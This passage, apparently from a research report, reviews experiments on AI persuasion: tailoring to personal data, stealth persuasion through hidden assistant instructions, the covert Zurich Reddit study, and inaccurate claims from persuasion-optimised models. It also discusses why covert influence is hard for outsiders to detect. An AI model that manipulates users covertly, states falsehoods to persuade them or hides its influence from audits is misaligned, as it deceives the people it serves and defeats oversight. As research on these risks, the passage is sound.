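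These cases differ in how long the deception has to last. The platform loses a sale every month once a product's appeal fades, so it has some reason to avoid products that disappoint quickly. An assistant that learns from ratings given during a conversation has no such reason, because the traveller gives her thumbs-up long before she gets to the airport. The ratings of Claude fit this pattern, since users rated conversations lower when they already regretted them, but not when the conversations had left them with a false belief. The loan company gets its signature the same evening. It becomes clear only months later whether the borrower could afford the loan, and the assistant will learn from that only if the company decides to count it as feedback.

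## What tailoring adds to persuasion in experiments

If the loan company starts tailoring its messages and more borrowers sign, it can't tell whether using their personal data caused the increase, because the new assistant may simply write better than whatever it replaced. To find out, the company would have to randomly assign borrowers to two versions of the assistant. Both would use the same model and have the same instructions to sell, but only one could see the borrower's data.

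A third group would help, in which each borrower gets messages the assistant tailored to someone else's data. If these borrowers accept as many loans as those who get messages tailored to their own data, the fit between message and borrower can't be the reason the messages work.

Several of the best-known results come from experiments that didn't compare a tailored message with an equally good untailored one.

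### Comparisons that don't isolate tailoring

In an experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some basic information about participants, their odds of moving towards their opponent's view were 81.2 per cent higher than for those who debated a human. This figure is widely quoted as a measure of the power of tailoring.

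The 81.2 per cent increase is in the odds that GPT-4 would persuade someone, not in the number of people it persuaded. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a person with a 50 per cent chance of being persuaded has odds of 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent gives 1.812, which is a chance of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64 per cent. Someone who started with a 20 per cent chance would go up to 31 per cent. These increases of 14 and 11 percentage points are still large.

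The comparison is also with human debaters, not with a GPT-4 that knew nothing about the participant. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4 without personal information was about as persuasive as a human opponent. This suggests that the information helped, but the evidence is indirect, because one version of GPT-4 can be significantly more persuasive than humans and the other not, even if the two hardly differ.

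Other comparisons isolate the effect of tailoring even less well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) mentions an experiment in which people gave more to charity after a personalised conversation with a chatbot than after an unpersonalised conversation about something unrelated. The increase may have come from the tailoring or just from talking about giving. The paper also cites a study in which personalised conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. That figure measures the effect of the whole conversation, including any facts that would have persuaded people without tailoring.

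Some studies do have a proper generic message, but they measure how persuasive people think a message is rather than whether it changes their minds. Matz and colleagues (2024, *Scientific Reports*) found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched characteristics such as their personality or values. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political ads matched to personality, in which people again rated the matched ads as more persuasive than generic ones. A reader may rate a message highly because it expresses what she already thinks, so a high rating doesn't show that the message changed her mind.

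### The same model with and without the data

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran an experiment on 8,587 Americans with all three groups, plus a control group that read nothing. GPT-4 wrote each participant outside the control group a message of about 200 words supporting a position on one of four political issues. For some participants, it received one to nine facts about them, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and an instruction to use these facts without mentioning them. For others, it received incorrect facts or none.

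The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points compared with the control group:

| Issue | Right profile | Wrong profile | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four (weighted) | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

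Overall, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though chance could easily explain the gap. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the largest plausible gain from tailoring at about one point. Messages based on nine facts about a person did no better than messages based on one.

The NATO results show how much the choice of comparison matters. Messages for the right profile beat messages for the wrong profile by 4.7 points, so an experiment with only those two groups would have made tailoring look very effective, but the generic message beat both. The facts about the reader evidently mattered, but writing for a particular type of reader seems to have made the messages less persuasive overall. If GPT-4 is told to persuade a retired nurse, for example, it may drop the best general argument to make room for one about hospitals.

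Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what different groups believe. Or it may have been right about the average member of a group but written for a stereotype that put real members off. Participants who read a tailored message were also 3 percentage points more likely to think that an AI had written it, so some may have noticed something odd.

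The psychologists Teeny and Matz objected that none of this shows that AI can't make tailoring work. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and noted that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with about 3,700 Americans in total. GPT-4 argued against each participant's view on either immigration or politics in the classroom. Most versions of its argument moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. A message tailored to the participant's views and background, including occupation and city, was not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

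The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a half-point gain from tailoring. Detecting a gain of that size would have required roughly nine times as many people.

Argyle and colleagues also had a language model summarise the main argument of each message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in style, but their main arguments were largely the same. The researchers wanted this because they were testing the effect of customising a message, not of choosing a better argument. GPT-4 was left to decide what would convince each person, and it mostly gave everyone the same reasons in different words, which is a fairly weak form of tailoring. In Tappin and colleagues' experiment with ready-made video ads, where tailoring substantially increased persuasion on immigration, different people saw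 entirely different ads.

### A study large enough to find a small effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, enough to settle whether tailoring adds half a point on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement. Most participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

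The researchers varied several things at once and at random, so the study shows how tailoring compares with other ways of making an AI more persuasive:

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | about 9 |
| A reward model picks each reply (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
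| A reward model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Personal data made the smallest difference, adding about 5 per cent to the effect of an untailored conversation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase, 0.22 to 0.64 points, excludes zero. Earlier experiments that found no effect were too small to detect one of this size.

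The average covers several methods. The simplest was to include the participant's initial opinion and her written reasons for it in the model's prompt. This made no measurable difference in one set of conversations and added 0.62 points in another. Another method was to fine-tune open models on persuasive conversations that included this information and nine facts such as age, party and trust in AI. This had no measurable effect (0.02 points).

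The reward model is the closest thing in the study to the loan assistant, because it had learned from recorded changes of opinion and could use the same personal data to choose a reply. With open models, personal data added 0.89 points in one condition with a reward model and 0.94 in another, compared with an average of about 0.2 in the two conditions without one. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if there were no real difference, so it is suggestive but not strong evidence that models trained on outcomes make better use of personal data. In the third experiment, which used commercial models, personal data added more without the reward model (0.77 points) than with it (0.35).

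These figures measure the effect of having information about someone before the conversation starts. They don't include the effect of what the model learns during the conversation, because the untailored version could also respond to the participant's replies. Some of what people would call tailoring therefore counts towards the 8.5 points. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved people about 3 to 3.6 points more than a single written message from the same model, though a conversation can also include more arguments.

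#### What worked better

Larger models were generally more persuasive, but how a developer trained a model after the initial stage could matter more than its size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. Using the reward model raised the effect of a small open Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This is the 51 per cent gain reported in the study's abstract, and it made the small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

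The models used one of eight strategies, which the researchers assigned at random. The most persuasive was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Two of the others adapt to the listener. In moral reframing, the persuader presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, and in deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible, by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. The researchers caution that these strategies may work better for human persuaders, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

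Strategies that led to more checkable claims tended to persuade more. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the change, because an instruction to use evidence changes other things about a conversation too. But the same pattern held across models and training methods, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness between experimental conditions.

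#### The loss of accuracy

Many of those claims were wrong. The researchers extracted 466,769 claims and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive models and methods often did worse:

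- When the March 2025 GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10.
- The same version was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was much less persuasive.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points, although nobody had trained it to prefer false claims.

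The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the false claims appeared because a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of well-supported ones.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, training, strategy and use of personal data. It was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. An operator could get most of this effect without knowing anything about the person. This suggests that the loan company's best investment is an assistant that tells everyone a great deal about loans, and that some of what it says will be false.

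### Charity appeals and hidden sensors

Opinions on national policy may be an unusually hard case for tailoring. Caffier and colleagues tested tailoring on charitable donations. Each participant saw six short posts asking for donations to different cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and herself. Either GPT-4.5 or a human wrote each post. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a person with the opposite characteristics.

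In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong profile raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7 per cent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 per cent for generic posts and 11.0 per cent for posts tailored to the wrong profile. Tailored posts thus raised nearly a quarter more than generic ones, but the difference was only about a quarter of a cent per post. Participants saw all six posts at once, so some of the gain may have been money they would otherwise have given to the other charities.

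The two experiments used the same AI-written posts but had different participants and human writers. In the second experiment, the writers were ordinary Americans who wrote their tailored posts for people like themselves, with a prize for the most successful. The gain may therefore be partly due to these writers, though Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

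In both experiments, AI-written posts tailored to the wrong profile got fewer likes and lower persuasiveness ratings than generic AI posts. The penalty for a wrong profile was less clear in what people gave. As in the earlier three-message example, tailoring a message to a wrong guess about a person can work less well than not tailoring it.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested tailoring based on data that people don't knowingly provide. Twenty-four participants each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions, while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements after each reply. The participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

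While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all the conversations, access to the data was associated with 0.57 points more movement towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. Participants moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without.

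That is a very large effect for this research. On a scale from 0 to 100, it would be about 9.5 points, more than twenty times the effect of personal data in the *Science* study. However, the chatbot without the data also lacked the instruction to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone. That instruction may have changed the chatbot's style in ways unrelated to the participant's heartbeat. For example, 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark when it had the data and the instruction, compared with 92 per cent when it had neither. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers would have to give the chatbot the same instruction with another person's heartbeat data. The study also had only 24 participants, and the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points on the original scale, so the true effect could be much smaller.

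### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the system knew | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Basic personal information | Human debaters | Odds of moving towards the opponent 81.2% higher |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine facts | Generic message, same model | 4.8 points against 6.2 for generic; not a reliable difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and prior views | Generic message, same model | No clear difference |
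| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Prior opinion and reasons, sometimes nine further facts | Same models without the data | 0.43 points added to 8.5 |
| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts | No reliable gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | Generic posts | 13.7% of bonus against 11.1% |
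| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Same model without the data or the instruction to adapt | 0.57 points added on a seven-point scale |

Differences in what the tailored version was compared with explain a good part of the disagreement. The two most striking results in the table come from experiments in which the tailored and untailored versions differed in something besides the data. When the same model wrote both versions under nearly the same instructions, tailoring added little or nothing to opinion change, and the clearest gain was a quarter of a cent.

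The type of data used for tailoring may matter too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the outcome measured. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits and found an advantage, whereas the studies of opinion change that found little or none mostly used demographic and political facts. Personality could be more useful than those facts for predicting what persuades someone, and Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) treat the benefits of personality-based targeting as well established in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. But the first two groups of researchers asked people how persuasive the messages were, so their results may reflect that measure rather than the type of data. An experiment that used both kinds of data and measured changes of opinion would tell these explanations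 apart.

Ratings can also miss an effect, so testing whether a message worked requires measuring what it was supposed to change. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people rated tailored and generic AI posts almost identically (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but tailored posts brought in more money than generic ones when human and AI posts were combined. In Wei and colleagues' study, the chatbot's advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points after participants learned about the sensors, but there was no clear sign that its advantage in changing their opinions shrank too.

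The topic probably matters as well. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, the tailored message scored 1.7 points higher than the generic one on digital privacy, though this difference was not reliable, and 4.7 points lower on sanctions against China. The arguments for a policy may work about equally well on nearly everyone. Reasons for giving to a charity or taking out a loan probably vary more between people, but there is much less evidence about such decisions.

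Topic can't explain everything, though, because on immigration Tappin and colleagues found a large gain and Argyle and colleagues found none. A more likely reason is how each system chose messages for people. Tappin and colleagues' model had learned from thousands of people's reactions to the ads it was choosing from. GPT-4, which Argyle and colleagues used, had only a description of the person and its general knowledge, much like the digital twins that relied on stereotypes. Personal data added 0.9 points when a reward model picked open models' replies, which fits this explanation.

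### What nobody has tried

In every experiment in the table, the system had only survey answers, basic personal details or a few minutes of bodily signals, whereas the loan assistant has months of a person's own conversations. More data of the kind used in the experiments seems to add little, as the messages based on nine facts showed. But a record of every time a woman changed her mind, and what she had just been told, is quite different from "female, 42, votes Labour".

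These experiments also haven't fully tested tailoring by a model trained on outcomes. The reward model in the *Science* study could only choose among replies that followed the same strategy. It could pick the better of two factual arguments for someone, but it couldn't learn which people respond to stories and which to statistics. The researchers expect that choosing between strategies would have worked better. Each test of persuasion on a given topic also ended after a single message or conversation, so the system couldn't try a different approach in a later conversation if the first one failed.

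The models are also old, with the newest in the table dating from spring 2025. Later models may be better at writing for an individual instead of a stereotype, but they may also be better at writing for everybody, in which case tailoring could add as little as before.

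## Whether the effects survive outside the experiment

In most experiments on tailoring, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. A borrower using a loan company's assistant has only asked for help with her budget. An assistant that influences paid participants may fail to influence someone who closes the app or never brings up the subject.

### When people have agreed to listen

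AI can now out-persuade some of the best human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In three of them, AI models or human persuaders argued for UK policies in chats that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000.

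The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political subject:

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

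The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it didn't reliably make them more persuasive. Normally the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

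The AI evidently won by making more claims, not by reading people better. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. One possible reason, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, is that someone who hears more arguments is more likely to hear one that suits her. If so, making many claims can partly substitute for tailoring. A persuader who can make 37 claims hardly needs to know in advance which one will work, but an assistant that can slip only one sentence into a chat about budgeting does.

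Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

However, a lender wants signatures and doesn't need people's opinions to change for long. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The canvassers might have done better in person, but nobody tested this. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

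AI can also persuade people to sign petitions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for about seven minutes on average. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

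Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, it raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 points. A version that could mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already did.

The experiments in which tailoring added little mostly measured opinions, so they may be a poor guide to how much tailoring would increase sales. If a conversation works largely by getting people to act when they were already willing to, the loan company might gain more by using its data to find those people than to reword the message.

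### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Stealth persuasion is persuasion slipped into a conversation that the person began for another purpose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested it on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and paid people to use it for four weeks so that they would get used to it. Then they randomly divided the users into three groups for another eight weeks:

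- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was to do so only when the conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two.
- For 1,106 people, the assistant had no such instruction.
- For 632 people, the assistant also had no such instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

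Participants chose what to talk about, though they had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid. The results, counted in the direction that the chatbot argued, were:

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Estimated change in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

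The confidence interval for the 0.034 estimate runs from zero to 0.069, so the effect could be even smaller, and the one-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance.

Part of the problem was that many people never saw the message. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave users in all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations.

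The message also had little effect on the people who heard it. Being in the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. If the group's whole effect of 0.034 standard deviations came from those people, their views moved by about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51), a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views moved no further. The passages that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

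Some users seem to have noticed the influence, since the stealth group rated the assistant slightly higher for bias and intent to persuade, by about 0.13 points each on a five-point scale, and was a little less willing to keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the other participants, but they were being paid to do so. An operator could try to influence users more strongly, but would be more likely to be discovered. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once.

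#### What the experiment leaves open

This study is the best available evidence on covert persuasion in ordinary use, and its results are reassuring about the case it tested, in which a company adds one hidden instruction on one policy. The researchers picked basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

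But the assistant didn't optimise its messages to influence each user. Its instruction was the same for everyone except for the side it took. It didn't use a model of the user to score alternative replies, and it didn't learn from the user's reactions. Velez and colleagues did use an automatic method to refine the instruction's wording, but they refined it for how often and how naturally the assistant raised the subject and for balance between the two sides, not for how far it moved people.

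Tailoring alone probably wouldn't have increased the effect much, since it adds little on average in the laboratory. Even the 70 per cent gain that Tappin and colleagues got from matching video ads to people would raise the effect only from 0.034 to about 0.06.

The choice of subject could matter much more. Before the main experiment, the same researchers ran a pilot in which they paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health to half the users and to give the other half a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. The pilot wasn't preregistered, but its effect was five times that of the eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

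Velez and colleagues write that a company wanting meaningful persuasion "needs to engage in overt persuasion", but their pilot suggests otherwise, since those users also didn't know about the instruction. Hidden influence seems to work moderately well when the subject is already under discussion and badly when the assistant has to bring it up. The loan case is closer to the pilot, because a woman who asks about her budget has raised the subject of money herself.

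### The experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people mark replies that change their minds. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes a process much like the loan assistant's. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a language model chose one through a knockout tournament, and the poster saw only that reply.

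The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. The generic method used only the post. The tailored method also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had predicted from their last 100 posts and comments. The third method used a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had changed people's minds.

The outcome was whether the reply earned that mark, called a "delta", from the poster:

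| Replies | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Tailored | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned on past successes | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

Tailoring made little visible difference, but the experiment was far too small to show whether it helps. The researchers excluded posts that had since been deleted, which left 478. With about 160 posts per method, the true difference could plausibly range from 7 points in favour of the generic replies to 9 points in favour of the tailored ones. The method that learned from the forum's own records did worst, so operators can't count on past successes to show them what will work.

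The comparison with humans is weak because nobody randomly assigned human users to posts. The human figure of 2.7 per cent is also an average over everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote hastily, while the AI always sent the best of 16 attempts. Comparing the AI with the forum's experts is fairer. The tailored replies had a higher success rate than 98 per cent of users who had already earned at least 30 deltas, though those users were answering other posts in an earlier year.

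Discarding the deleted posts may also have made the AI look more persuasive than it was. If none of them had led to a delta, the tailored replies' success rate would have been about 8 per cent instead of 18. A delta is also a public gesture, made on a forum where people are supposed to be open to changing their minds, and it doesn't show how far a view moved or whether the change lasted.

None of the posters had agreed to take part, or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics. The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know they are being watched. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and the researchers planned to tell the community afterwards. When the experiment became public, Reddit threatened legal action and the university said the findings would not be published, so outsiders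 can't properly check them. The researchers could have asked users to consent to a study without telling them which comments belonged to it. This would have made the experiment somewhat less realistic, but users could have declined to take part.

The Reddit results and the eight-week experiment are less contradictory than they look, because people who post on ChangeMyView have already chosen the subject, set aside time and asked to hear the other side. The people who used the assistant in the eight-week experiment had done none of these things.

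### A relationship as a source of attention

An assistant that someone talks to every day, as a friend, doesn't have to compete for their attention, because they come back on their own and bring up their own worries. Barnes made much the same argument in 2021, before anyone could test it.

The UK AI Security Institute has since run a month-long experiment, which Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A steering vector is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. Kirk and colleagues used one to make five versions of a Llama model, from cold and tool-like to very warm and friend-like. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some discussed personal matters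 and others policy.

At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people who talked to the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average over the month, and this difference grew. They were also more interested in AI companionship in future. The moderately friendly version had the strongest effects, while the friendliest put some people off.

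About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that this pattern would appear in one more person for every 23 given a friendlier version rather than a colder one. In her talk on the institute's work, Gausen called such patterns addiction-like. The researchers are more cautious in the paper. They found no discernible effect of friendliness on emotional or social health, and suggest the more likely problem is that using the AI takes time from better activities.

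Kirk and colleagues didn't try to persuade anyone, so the study can't show that an attached user is easier to persuade. Their closest measure was reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice. Friendliness raised it by only 2.7 points, but talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6, and that gap widened over the month. A month with a friendlier version also made people 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. So repeated contact with an AI can change beliefs, though perhaps mainly beliefs about AI itself.

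Half the participants used a version of the AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. Surprisingly, this mostly made no difference to how much they liked it or how attached they became. Even participants whose AI had no access to their earlier chats found the friendlier versions about 13 points more personalised.

The eight-week experiment partly tests whether familiarity makes people easier to persuade. Its participants had used the assistant for a month before the persuasion began, and those who trusted it more shifted slightly more (0.060 standard deviations versus 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Trust in the assistant averaged only 3.4 on a five-point scale by then, which is well short of friendship. No one has yet tested how much a trusted companion can persuade people over months or years.

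### Attention, stable views and cost

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but thinks they measure the "easy" part of persuasion. In his view, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. Both obstacles existed before AI, and making AI more eloquent doesn't remove them.

The eight-week experiment supports his point about attention, and so does data on what people discuss with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a week would still get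 10,000 such requests a week, which could matter in a close local race.

Cost is another reason for doubt. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful but not dramatic. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the same research found traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

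That estimate dates from when chatbots were only about as persuasive as campaign ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that newer models were more persuasive than the ads. A conversation with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. If chatbots now persuade one and a half times as many of the people they reach, and reaching each person costs the same, the estimate falls to between $32 and $50.

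The estimate also assumes that a campaign has to pay to bring people to its chatbot. The loan company doesn't, because its users are already there, and adding a sentence to a reply costs almost nothing. The main risks for such an operator are getting caught and losing customers who become suspicious. The arguments that people's views are stable and their attention is scarce are also weaker here. Someone whose car has just broken down probably has no long-held opinion about which lender to use, and she is paying close attention to money.

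### Influence that averages would miss

Sceptics can also point out that covert AI persuasion has not yet caused a large, well-documented change in public opinion. The usual reply, which is partly right, is that covert influence on individuals would be hard to detect in public statistics.

Suppose an assistant has a million users, and 50,000 of them, give or take a few thousand, take out a loan in an ordinary month. If covert tailoring adds 1,000 loans, nobody looking at the monthly total will notice. The company could detect the effect by switching the tailoring off for a random half of its users. The half still receiving it would take out about 500 more loans than the other half, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 220. After a few months, the company would be fairly sure of the effect, but people outside the company still wouldn't know about it.

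Influence is even harder to see when it moves people in opposite directions, because the shifts partly cancel out in the average. In the eight-week experiment, the assistant argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. If each person had moved 0.36 standard deviations in the direction the assistant argued, average support would have fallen by only about 0.10 standard deviations. With equal numbers on each side, it wouldn't have changed. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which way the assistant had pushed each person.

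Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it by repeatedly asking it the same questions and watching for a change in its answers. This would have caught the change in Grok's answers, but it would probably miss an assistant that changes its answers only for users with a certain history. Williams and colleagues trained a model like this, which gave harmful advice to the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable.

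So a lack of visible effects in national polls or lending figures is weak evidence that nothing is happening. A randomised experiment that follows individuals provides stronger evidence, because it can detect effects that aggregate figures would hide. If someone would have taken a large effect in such an experiment as proof, but dismisses a small one by saying that real operators are better at concealment, no evidence could count against their claim.

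The objection that the eight-week experiment didn't optimise against individuals is fair only if the objector is willing to predict what an experiment that did so would find. They might predict that, when a user raises a subject herself, an assistant that uses her data to score its replies will sell at least 5 per cent more loans than the same assistant without her data. A large trial with ordinary users could show that prediction to be false.

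## The argument that surveillance at scale makes the relationship abusive

Even if a large trial with ordinary users found that the loan assistant sold no more loans with the borrower's data than without it, some critics would still object, because the company can study her closely and she can't study it in return. A few writers have called relationships like this abusive.

Maria Farrell made this argument about smartphones in *How to fix our disturbingly unequal relationship with smartphones* (2019), an essay for The Conversationalist. She recounts a 2019 talk in Austria where she asked the audience to raise a hand if they liked or loved their smartphones, and nearly everyone did. When she asked who trusted theirs, one young man raised his hand and then wavered. She told them that "love without trust is the definition of an abusive relationship".

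In the essay, Farrell borrows three questions that the British charity Women's Aid suggests to people who wonder whether their partner is abusive. Does the partner keep them from friends or family, make it hard for them to study or work, or constantly check up on them? Farrell thinks a phone's owner could answer yes to all three. A phone does track its owner, but the other two answers are harder to justify, since a phone that distracts someone at work doesn't stop her from going there.

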